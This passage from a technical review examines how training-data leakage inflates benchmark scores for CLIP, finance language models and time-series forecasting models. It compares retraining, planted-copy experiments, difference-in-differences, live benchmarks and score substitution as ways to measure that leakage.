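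An overlapping team later challenged that conclusion in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024). They trained classifiers on hand-labelled images to separate photographs from renditions such as sketches, paintings and clip art. At a strict threshold, renditions made up at least 7.9% of the deduplicated LAION corpus, and at least 6.4% after the earlier pruning for all six test sets. The model trained on the pruned data had therefore seen millions of renditions, though none that closely matched the test images.

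The new team built a corpus of 57 million natural images and trained CLIP on it. For comparison, they trained one model on a random LAION sample of the same size and another on the natural corpus with 13 million images replaced by renditions. They removed images of the wrong type from the test sets. The table shows average accuracy on these cleaned tests.

| Training data, 57 million images each | Natural images | Renditions |
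|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Natural images with 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random LAION sample | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Accuracy on renditions more than doubled when renditions replaced some of the natural images in the training set. Corpus size and training settings were the same, so only the content of the images plausibly explains such a large gap. Models trained only on natural images also did much worse than models trained on a random sample at every corpus size tested, from 4 million to 57 million images.

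The earlier experiment estimates how much CLIP gained from close matches, and its estimate of about five points on sketches still stands. The later one also removes CLIP's general exposure to drawings. The earlier experiment's smaller deletion gives the better clean score for predicting how CLIP will do on new sketches. The later experiment's larger deletion is better evidence about whether CLIP can recognise a style it has never seen, and it undermines the earlier explanation that CLIP learned to do this from the scale and diversity of its training data. The 2023 paper had already noted that its pruning did not test this, because the researchers could not reliably identify every image of a given style.

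Neither experiment gives a clean score for OpenAI's original CLIP, whose training images are not public. That model scored 42.3% on ImageNet-Sketch, less than the pruned LAION models. On ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs, it scored 31.4%, while the model trained on LAION-400M scored 21.6%. Because the differences are this large, close matches may not have helped both models equally.

The result applies more directly to the released OpenCLIP model trained on LAION-400M, which scored 49.4% on sketches. Without ImageNet's images in the corpus, pruning for ImageNet-Sketch again lowered accuracy by 5.4 points, which suggests a clean score of about 44% for the released model. That score could be lower, because the released model was trained on the corpus without deduplication and may have seen some close matches many times.

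### Date-limited language models for stock returns

Finance researchers often test a forecasting method on past markets. Such a test has look-ahead bias if it uses information that nobody had at the time. *Does Training on Future Data Pay?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a forecast for January 2010 that uses returns only up to December 2009 but comes from a model trained on data through 2015. The later data can affect the forecast through the model's weights.

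In *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) trained two series of language models, ChronoBERT and ChronoGPT, that avoid this problem. Each series started with a model trained on text from before 2000. For every later year through 2024, they continued training the previous year's model on that year's text. To check for leaks, they asked each ChronoBERT model to fill in the name of the president inaugurated after a given election. No model correctly named a first-term president elected after its cutoff. This suggests that the training text was dated correctly, though a small leak might not be enough to teach a model the answer.

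The researchers then used several language models to forecast the next day's stock returns from news headlines. Each model turned the headlines into vectors, and a regression fitted to earlier months turned the vectors into forecasts. For each model, a simulated portfolio bought the 10% of stocks with the best forecasts and bet against the 10% with the worst. The table shows each portfolio's Sharpe ratio (average return divided by the variability of returns) from January 2008 to July 2023. For the two Chrono models, the researchers used only versions trained on text from before the year of the forecast.

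| Language model | Parameters | Training text ends | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | December 2023 | 4.90 |
| ChronoBERT | 149 million | Before each forecast year | 4.80 |
| ChronoGPT | 124 million | Before each forecast year | 4.48 |
| BERT | 110 million | October 2018 | 4.18 |

He and colleagues found no significant difference between Llama and ChronoBERT, and inferred that look-ahead bias is modest in this task. The comparison could support that inference if Llama had no disadvantage that offset the benefit of training on later text. Llama has 54 times as many parameters, which should help it. If its other differences from ChronoBERT did not hurt its performance, look-ahead bias could explain at most the 0.10 gap between the two models.

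But Llama may be at a disadvantage because it reads text only from left to right, as ChronoGPT does. He and colleagues suggest that ChronoBERT, which reads each passage in both directions, is slightly better suited to this task. ChronoBERT's Sharpe ratio was 0.32 higher than ChronoGPT's, although both were trained on the same dated text. If left-to-right reading lowered Llama's Sharpe ratio by as much, its other advantages would have raised it by 0.42, and look-ahead bias could account for some or all of that. The gap between Llama and ChronoGPT, which read text the same way, is also 0.42 and is statistically significant.

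The difference in Sharpe ratio between Llama and ChronoBERT is not statistically significant, but it could still be real. The reported p-values imply a standard error of about 0.21 for the difference, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about −0.3 to 0.5. Even before allowing for size and architecture, the data can't rule out a Llama advantage of a tenth of its Sharpe ratio.

Using each yearly Chrono model for the whole test period gives much better evidence than the Llama comparison that the effect is modest. The 2024 version was trained on text from every year of the test and the 1999 version on text from none of them, yet performance was similar across the series. All versions share the same architecture and size, and the later ones had more training, which should have added to any benefit from test-period text. Newer text may still have made the models worse at interpreting older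 news and hidden a bias.

*Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) proposes measuring look-ahead bias by comparing a date-limited model with an ordinary model of similar size, and calls the date-limited models a "conservative lower bound" for this purpose. But the ordinary model may still have better data and more training, in which case the gap between their scores overstates the bias. The date-limited model's score is more convincing as a lower bound on what a good model could achieve without later data.

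### Forecasting models retrained for each year

In *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance*, Rahimikia, Ni and Wang (2025) applied date limits to forecasting models. They trained small versions of Chronos and TimesFM from scratch on stock returns, with a separate model for each year. The resulting FinText collection contains 613 models.

The retrained models did better than the released ones. When forecasting American stocks from 512 days of past returns, the released large Chronos model produced a Sharpe ratio of 2.92 before trading costs. A small Chronos model retrained each year reached 5.42. The new models probably did better because they learned from stock returns, while the original learned from a general mixture of series. Rahimikia and colleagues also attribute the improvement to financial training data. They do not present the gap as a measure of look-ahead bias. That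 reading would imply that seeing the future made the released model worse.

The choice of financial data had a similarly large effect. Adding foreign returns and other financial series to an American corpus raised the Sharpe ratio of a 20-million-parameter TimesFM model by 4.00 on the same task. An ordinary model could therefore gain much from later data and still perform worse than a date-limited model trained on a more suitable corpus.

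Chen and colleagues avoided most of this problem by comparing the FinText yearly models with one another. For each monthly forecast, they gave several models the same past returns. The benchmark model had trained on data up to the end of the previous year, and the others had trained on one, two or three more years of data. They tested five model variants at four forecast lengths. With American training data, the later models had larger squared errors on the American market in 18 of the 20 combinations. The median increase was 5.9% of the error from forecasting the historical average.

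They also compared two updates that each added one year of training data. Adding the last full year before the forecast lowered the error by 0.7 percentage points on the same scale, while adding the year that contained the start of the forecast period raised it by 5.7 points. Results were similar for 13 other markets. The effect of ordinary ageing of the training data therefore seems too small to explain the change.

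Chen and colleagues suggest that patterns from later markets may be less useful for forecasting earlier ones. That is plausible over long periods, but less convincing as an explanation for such a sharp change from one year to the next. They also point out that each yearly model was trained independently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the added data. Averaging over many years and five variants should reduce the effect of unlucky runs, but the variants use the same training data.

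The effect also depended on the corpus. Among models trained on returns from around the world, those trained on later data did slightly better than the benchmark on the American market, by a median of 1.4 points. Later data can therefore help or hurt a forecast of the same market, and the date overlap alone isn't enough to tell which. Chen and colleagues consider a model trained on later data unsuitable for a historical test, whatever its effect on accuracy.

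Economic statistics need a further precaution, because agencies revise them after publication. *MACROCAST* (2026) presents a forecasting model trained on artificial series, some generated from the figures available at each date. It matches or outperforms Chronos-2 on American economic data. As with ChronoBERT and Llama, the new model is a useful clean alternative, but comparing them can't show how much Chronos-2 benefited from leakage, because the two models differ in much more than their access to later figures.

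### How the three cases compare

| Models | Who trained the clean version | What they removed | What the conclusion is about |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3 | The original developers | Two years of structures | AlphaFold 3 in general |
| CLIP | Academic researchers using OpenCLIP's code | About 6% of images, or a whole style in the later study | CLIP models in general |
| ChronoBERT and ChronoGPT | Finance researchers with new models | All text after each cutoff | Look-ahead bias in return forecasts, including Llama's |
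| FinText | Finance researchers using existing architectures | The original corpus, replaced with dated financial data | Training methods for finance |

The AlphaFold 3 retraining comes closest to standing in for a released model. Its developers kept the architecture and nearly the whole recipe, and the extra data they removed probably makes the result conservative. Their main conclusion, that AlphaFold 3 places ligands better than classical programs, is also supported by a wide margin. However, the 76% success rate applies only to the 2019 version, and the standard model could be several points better on new structures.

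The CLIP researchers had less access to the original model but measured the leak's effect more directly, because they trained models on both the full and the pruned data. AlphaFold 3's developers could have provided similar evidence by publishing PoseBusters scores for both the released and retrained models.

In finance, the best-matched comparisons are between yearly versions of the same small model, so they provide little evidence about Llama or the released Chronos. To estimate look-ahead bias in the released Chronos, researchers would have to retrain it several times on its original mixture of sources, cutting off every source at a later date each time.

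## Testing the released checkpoint without retraining it

Researchers can also look for a leak's effect in the released weights. They then don't have to assume that pretraining twice would produce nearly the same model, but they do need another assumption, usually that the leaked data and some comparison data would have been equally hard for the model if neither had leaked.

### Rain gauges inside and outside Chronos's training data

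Yang and colleagues made such a comparison for four released Chronos models, with 20 million to 709 million parameters. Chronos's training files include daily rainfall from the US Historical Climatology Network, a group of weather stations chosen for their long, reliable records. The files don't include data from the other gauges in the same national archive. The researchers took 300 test windows from each group, all from 2010 to 2014. Each window has 512 days of past rainfall and 64 days to forecast.

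They checked the training files value by value. After they converted the units, 299 of the 300 windows from the corpus gauges matched the files on every day, and they dropped the other one. For the gauges outside the corpus, they could check only the list of datasets, so they may have overlooked a copy.

The usual forecasting scores were of no use here because about 73% of days were dry, so the median forecast was nearly always zero, whichever model made it. The smallest model had the same mean absolute scaled error as each larger one on at least 97% of windows. The team therefore used token cross-entropy, the loss that Chronos minimises in training. Chronos converts each value into one of a fixed set of tokens and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Cross-entropy sums the negative logarithms of the probabilities Chronos gave to the tokens that occurred, so lower is better.

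If training on a gauge's record had helped, cross-entropy should have been lower on the corpus gauges, but it was higher for all four models. For the 46-million-parameter model, it averaged 139.7 nats on the corpus gauges and 134.7 on the others. Leakage could still have helped if the corpus gauges were already harder to forecast. Singh warns that leaked and unleaked examples often differ in difficulty, format or popularity.

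The corpus gauges were indeed harder. Yang and colleagues measured each window's difficulty, $d$, without using any model. They divided the average daily rainfall over the 64 forecast days by the average day-to-day change over the previous 512 days. They then fitted

$$\text{CE} = \alpha + \beta\,\mathbf{1}[\text{in corpus}] + \gamma d + \varepsilon,$$

where CE is the cross-entropy and $\beta$ is the gap that remains between the two groups at equal difficulty. A negative $\beta$ would mean that the model did better on the gauges it had trained on.

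For the 46-million-parameter model, $\beta$ was 3.15 nats, with a 95% interval from −6.46 to 12.89. The largest advantage consistent with the data is therefore 6.46 nats, or 4.8% of the average for the other gauges. With an advantage of that size, the model would give each observed value about 10% more probability on average. This upper limit ranged from 4.8% to 5.2% across the four models. Allowing for neighbouring gauges recording the same storms raised the limits to between 5.2% and 5.7%.

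These limits depend on the adjustment, which assumes that cross-entropy rises linearly with $d$, that the two groups overlap in difficulty, and that they don't differ in any other way that matters. Three other measures of difficulty gave limits between 0.8% and 3.3%, all tighter than the published figure.

The researchers also ran a check that needs no measure of difficulty. As controls, they scored five models from the Moirai, TimesFM and Lag-Llama families, none of which has the corpus gauges in its listed training data. All five also did worse on the corpus gauges, by 0.06 to 0.14 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 to 0.08 for the Chronos models. Subtracting the controls' average gap from Chronos's leaves an advantage of about 1.2% for Chronos on the gauges in its training data, with an interval from a 5.8% advantage to a 3.3% disadvantage. This check assumes that the same gauges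 are equally hard for other architectures, which is doubtful for TimesFM, whose loss followed $d$ much more closely than the other models' did.

The study had an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 11.5%, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. The upper limit is below 11.5% because the observed gap was in the opposite direction from the one leakage would produce. The evidence against an advantage of, say, 8% comes from that direction, and a study of this size could easily have missed an advantage that large.

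The limit also applies to only part of a leak's possible effect. The gauges outside the corpus were typically 39 kilometres from one inside it, and their records had a median correlation of 0.63 with those of nearby corpus gauges. Chronos had also trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that covers the same days. Forecasts for both groups of gauges therefore benefited from indirect leakage and from general training on American weather. Those benefits cancel out in the comparison, which measures only the extra benefit of training on a gauge's own record.

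### Planting copies in trained models

Yang and colleagues tested how much exposure a model needs before a leak can be detected. They planted rainfall records in a small corpus and continued training six released models on it. The corpus had 8,000 ordinary windows and 180 planted ones, each appearing 1 to 32 times. Some planted windows appeared as exact copies, some only as close imitations (correlation 0.99), and some only in blends with other windows. The models trained on the corpus ten times, so a window with two copies counted as 20 exposures. Another 400 windows were left out as controls.

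All the models improved at rainfall in general, so a planted window had to improve more than the controls did. The researchers applied two tests to each group of ten windows. The share test required at least four of the ten to improve more than 95% of the controls did. The mean test compared the group's average improvement with that of the controls. For two models, the researchers repeated the experiment and scored every window after each pass to observe the effect of fewer than ten exposures. The table shows the number of exposures at which each test first detected exact copies.

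| Model | Share test | Mean test | Second run, scored after each pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos, 46 million parameters | 20 | 40 | not run |
| Chronos, 709 million | 20 | 20 | 10 (share), 8 (mean) |
| TimesFM 1.0, 200 million | 10 | never | 9 (share) |
| TimesFM 2.0, 500 million | 10 | never | not run |
| Lag-Llama | 320 | 80 | not run |
| Moirai, small | never | never | not run |

The study's abstract gives the range as 8 to 80 exposures, with no detection in Moirai. For each model, that range uses the lowest number of exposures at which either test passed in either run. The 8 comes from the mean test on the larger Chronos model in the second run, and the 80 from the mean test on Lag-Llama. The range is 10 to 80 in the main run alone, and 10 to 320 by the share test alone. Lag-Llama's average improved detectably at 80 exposures, but it took 320 for half of its planted windows to stand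 out. The share test is the better guide for TimesFM, because all ten of its windows beat the controls at the highest dose, but by such different amounts that their average was too uncertain to pass the mean test.

TimesFM was also the only family in which the share test detected indirect leakage, starting at 40 exposures for close imitations and 20 for blends. In Lag-Llama, one group of blends passed the mean test at 10 exposures but not at any higher number, which looks like chance.

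These doses are far above what Chronos probably received. From its published sampling method, the researchers estimate that each day of a gauge's record appeared in about 1.2 unblended training examples and about 6 blended ones. Chronos would have seen only about one in 551 of the exact 576-day test windows. The planted experiment is therefore consistent with the small gap between the two groups of gauges, but it is weaker evidence that a single exposure has no effect. After one exposure, one of ten windows stood out in the larger Chronos model and none in TimesFM 1.0, but with so few windows the true shares could be as high as 45% and 31%.

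The planted copies also had several advantages over a leak in pretraining. They made up 19% of the corpus, the model saw them on every pass, and there was no later training to overwrite them. The thresholds in pretraining are probably higher, though nobody has tested this.

Adding a matched clean run can make such experiments more precise. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) describes training Pythia-160M for 400 more steps with some test questions planted in the data, alongside a matched clean continuation for each of five seeds. The researchers subtract the clean model's gap between planted and unplanted questions from the contaminated model's gap, which removes the effect of any difference in difficulty. Pythia may already have seen some of the questions, so they claim to measure only the effect of additional exposure.

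Planting a leak can also fail. Opoku and Banahene tried to leak ARC science questions into a model, having decided to continue only if accuracy on those questions rose by at least 5 points relative to the others. It fell by 22 points, and they discarded the experiment. The result for Moirai could likewise mean that the model memorises little, or that further training is a poor way to plant a leak in it. Yang and colleagues tried a learning rate ten times higher and scored the forecasts with TimesFM's loss, but still found nothing.

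### Why the Moirai comparison can still be right

These results don't conflict with GIFT-Eval, where the original Moirai did much better than its retrained version on some leaked datasets. The main reason is that the two studies removed different data. For GIFT-Eval, Aksu and colleagues retrained Moirai without any series from the leaked datasets. The retrained model therefore lost both the Loop Seattle series it was tested on and all the others that recorded the same traffic on the same days. In the rain-gauge study, both groups kept the equivalent of those neighbouring series. If a leak works mostly through related series, it could have a large effect in GIFT-Eval but almost none in the rain-gauge study.

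The amount of exposure may also differ. Moirai's published schedule implies that it went through its corpus more than once on average, but unevenly, so it may have seen some leaked series many times. The kind of data matters too. Rain on a given day is hard to predict from earlier days, while traffic follows regular daily and weekly patterns that a model could learn from the leaked series. Even within GIFT-Eval, the leak made almost no difference on restaurant visits and sales.

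The planted experiment provides little evidence about the Moirai models that seemed to gain most. It covers only the small Moirai, which had the smallest average gap in GIFT-Eval. Yang and colleagues could not train the large Moirai stably at any learning rate they tried, so its result is missing. Part of the gap in GIFT-Eval may come from the retraining itself, particularly for the large model on hourly M_DENSE data.

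### Following one model through its training

If a developer has saved checkpoints during training, an evaluator can compare a model with its own earlier state. Lesci and colleagues do this with difference-in-differences, a method from economics. Let $\bar Y_c(g)$ be the average log-likelihood that checkpoint $c$ gives to the batch of text used at training step $g$, where higher is better. Let $\bar Y_c(\infty)$ be the same average for held-out text that the model never trains on. The estimated memorisation of the batch at checkpoint $c$ is

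$$\hat\tau_{g,c} = \big[\bar Y_c(g)-\bar Y_{g-1}(g)\big] - \big[\bar Y_c(\infty)-\bar Y_{g-1}(\infty)\big].$$

The first bracket is how much the model has improved on the batch since just before training on it. The second is how much it has improved on the held-out text over the same period.

In an invented example, the batch's average rises from −2,100 to −2,040 and the held-out average rises from −2,050 to −2,000. The batch gained 60 and the held-out text gained 50, so the model's memorisation of the batch accounts for the extra 10. Comparing only the final averages would give −40 and wrongly suggest that training on the batch had hurt, because the batch was harder from the start.

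The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that without training on the batch, the model would have improved on it by as much as it improved on the held-out text. The two texts may differ in difficulty, but the difference has to stay constant. This assumption could fail for a mathematics benchmark if the held-out text were ordinary web pages and the model were learning mathematics faster than other subjects at the time. The method also assumes that the batch has no effect before the model trains on it, so if the model had already trained on a copy of the same text, the method would underestimate the effect.

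*Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) points out that all the texts share one set of weights, so training on the batch also changes the model's predictions for the held-out text. If a leak improves the model's general ability, both brackets rise and the estimate misses that part of the benefit.

Lesci and colleagues applied the method to the Pythia models, using about 14,300 training sequences, 2,000 held-out sequences and 96 checkpoints. Larger models memorised more and retained it for longer, while the smallest, with 70 million parameters, retained nothing measurable. For many batches, no significant memorisation remained at the end of the first pass through the data, and memorisation was strongest for the last batches. The pattern in the 12-billion-parameter model could be predicted from the 410-million-parameter model, so an evaluator might be able to study a smaller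 model from the same family instead.

The estimate describes one actual training run, so no second run is needed and variation between runs doesn't matter. The method could also use forecast error in place of log-likelihood. But it requires intermediate checkpoints, the training data and the order in which the data was used. Even with all of these, it would be awkward to apply to Chronos, because training drew on all 28 datasets from the beginning, so hardly any checkpoint would predate training on a leaked dataset. An evaluator would have to work with individual windows instead of whole datasets, and would need a record of when each window was sampled.

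*Recall Residualisation* proposes asking a language model for the benchmark's values directly, then removing the part of its forecasts that a linear regression can predict from those answers. Across four benchmarks and five leading language models, this reduced correlations of up to 0.93 between forecasts and outcomes to 0.17 or less. The drop is strong evidence of recall, but the remaining correlation is an unreliable estimate of skill. If a model recalled every value perfectly, the regression would remove all correlation with the outcomes, including any that came from forecasting skill. The method also doesn't suit models such as Chronos, which take only numbers as input and can't answer a question about a date.

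### Forecasts registered before the outcome exists

Testing a model on future data avoids the question of what it has seen. *TS-ARENA* (2026) presents a platform that collects forecasts before the outcomes exist, so neither direct nor indirect leakage is possible. In each round, the platform supplies the latest 1,000 values of a group of series and accepts forecasts only until the next value is due, which leaves 14 minutes for a series recorded every 15 minutes. It scores the forecasts once all the actual values have arrived, one or three days later.

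The platform started with 186 electricity series from Germany, Finland and the United States, covering prices, consumption and generation. Its first published results come from replaying 2025, with each model entering only after its release date. The replay produced more than 5,000 rounds and about 3.9 million scored values. Chronos-2 had the highest Elo rating (a score based on pairwise wins) at 1,289, followed by TiRex at 1,270 and a small version of Moirai 2.0 at 1,263. A baseline that repeats the previous season's values scored 922.

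The published intervals around these ratings are about 180 points wide, so the order of the leading models is uncertain. The intervals should show how much a rating would change with different rounds, but the team calculated them by shuffling the order of the rounds, so they show only how much a rating depends on that order. Chronos-2's interval is almost exactly as wide as the base Chronos-Bolt model's, even though Chronos-2 has 1,488 rounds and Chronos-Bolt has 5,090. The average errors aren't directly comparable either, because models that entered late were tested on different months.

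The first-generation large Moirai was rated 1,099, below all four Chronos-Bolt models and TimesFM 2.0. This is direct evidence of how the released weights perform on data they can't have been trained on. But the data is about electricity, so it can't show how much leakage had improved Moirai's scores on traffic data.

Comparing a model's old score with its score on new data doesn't settle that either, because the new data may be easier or harder. Yang and colleagues also collected rainfall data from June 2024 onwards, after Chronos was released. The 46-million-parameter model's cross-entropy was 10.2 nats lower on this data than on 2010–2014 data from the same pool of gauges, none of which were in the corpus. Comparing leaked old data with clean new data would have made Chronos look worse on gauges it had trained on. The researchers could tell the two periods apart from the shape of the rainfall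 records, without using a model.

Control models can also help separate leakage from a change in difficulty. *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested two language models on Google search trends from before and after their knowledge cutoff in June 2024. The scaled error rose from 0.514 to 0.594 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and from 0.606 to 0.681 for DeepSeek-V3. Two forecasting models whose training data should not have included either period did less than 2% worse after the cutoff, so the newer data was only slightly harder. The language models had probably benefited from leakage, but they were also given descriptions of current events and may have understood the older events better without remembering any search figures.

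New data also accumulates slowly. *LiveHouse-TS* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is a live benchmark with 17 datasets from 11 fields, a much broader range than electricity alone. Its main results cover ten of the datasets over about a month. Ranked by CRPS, Moirai 2.0 came first and Chronos-2 near the bottom of the pretrained models, almost the reverse of their order on three static benchmarks. Wen, Zhou and colleagues attribute this largely to changing data. However, TimesFM 2.5 had the best average rank for point forecasts but ranked below ARIMA, a classical method, on CRPS. That difference could also come from how the platform handled its probability forecasts. In four weekly CRPS rankings, the lead passed between Chronos-2, TiRex, TimesFM 2.5 and TabPFN-TS, and Moirai 2.0 was not among the leaders. A month is too short to establish a ranking or to attribute a change in it to leakage.

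### Unused data and replaced scores

Evaluators who can't wait can look for existing data that no model has trained on. In *TempusBench*, Goktas, Riaño-Briceño and colleagues (2026) assembled 73 datasets that they say are absent from the training corpora of all open forecasting models released so far. TiRex, TimesFM 2.5, Moirai 2.0 and Chronos-2 led on tasks with a single series. The same four led TS-Arena's ratings, though in a different order. That agreement is some reassurance that the models' reputations don't rest on leaked test data.

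This approach assumes that developers' lists of training data are complete and that no dataset appears in them under another name. Many of the 73 datasets come from public sites such as Kaggle, and they include exchange rates, share prices and Madrid air pollution up to 2022. Even if the models weren't trained on these exact series, they may have been trained on related series from the same dates, so indirect leakage remains possible. Liu and colleagues add that such datasets don't stay out of training data for long. Goktas and colleagues expect their own data to end up in developers' training sets eventually and are working on tests with regularly refreshed data.

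A test can be unsound even when its data is clean. Sundial, a pretrained model, won only about 3% of its comparisons on TempusBench and came last of 53 methods, far behind the method of repeating the previous season's values. On TS-Arena, Sundial was well ahead of that same method. A mistake in running the model seems a more likely explanation for this gap than a difference in ability.

The *fev-bench* benchmark keeps its public datasets and adjusts the scores of models that trained on them. Developers report which of the 100 tasks overlap with their model's training data, and the benchmark replaces the model's results on those tasks with the scores of Chronos-Bolt. The fev-bench team chose Chronos-Bolt because, when the benchmark was released, it was the strongest univariate model (one that forecasts each series only from its own past) that had not trained on any of the tasks. Dropping the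 overlapping tasks for one model would mean testing it on different tasks from the others, and dropping them for every model would shrink the benchmark with each new leak.

Substituting Chronos-Bolt's results on leaked tasks hardly matters for a model with few such tasks. TiRex had one and TimesFM 2.5 had ten. When the fev-bench team removed the ten tasks flagged for any model other than Moirai 2.0, the ranking of those models stayed the same. Moirai 2.0 had trained on data from 28 tasks, so more than a quarter of the results in its score come from Chronos-Bolt. That score is usable for placing Moirai 2.0 on the leaderboard, but it doesn't estimate how the model would score without leakage. The substitution lowers the score of a model that is better than Chronos-Bolt and raises the score of a worse one.

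The fev-bench paper describes live tests as unsuitable for everyday development because developers would wait months for results. It also rejects secret test data for this purpose, since organisers have to limit submissions and developers can't see where their models fail.

### The methods compared

The table includes leak-free retraining and paired retraining for comparison.

| Method | Model measured | Key assumption | Main cost | Access needed |
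|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leak-free retraining | A new model | Nothing that affects the score changes except the leak | A full training run | Recipe and most of the corpus |
| Paired retraining | Two new models | The leak helped the released model about as much | At least two training runs | A similar corpus and the leaked data |
| Comparing data inside and outside the corpus (Yang and colleagues) | The released checkpoint | The two groups are equally hard after adjustment | Finding matched data; wide margins of error | Weights and training files |
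| Planting copies (Yang and colleagues) | The released checkpoint after further training | Late, concentrated exposure resembles a leak in pretraining | Short training runs | Weights |
| Difference-in-differences (Lesci and colleagues) | One training run at its saved checkpoints | Parallel trends | Scoring many checkpoints | Intermediate weights, corpus and data order |
| Registered forecasts (TS-Arena) | The released checkpoint | Performance on the live series carries over to the intended use | Months of waiting; few subjects so far | Ability to run the model |
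| Unused data (TempusBench) | The released checkpoint | Developers' data lists are complete | Finding new datasets, which soon stop being new | Ability to run the model; data lists |
| Replaced scores (fev-bench) | The released checkpoint, except on leaked tasks | Developers report every overlap | No information about the leaked tasks | Ability to run the model; developers' reports |
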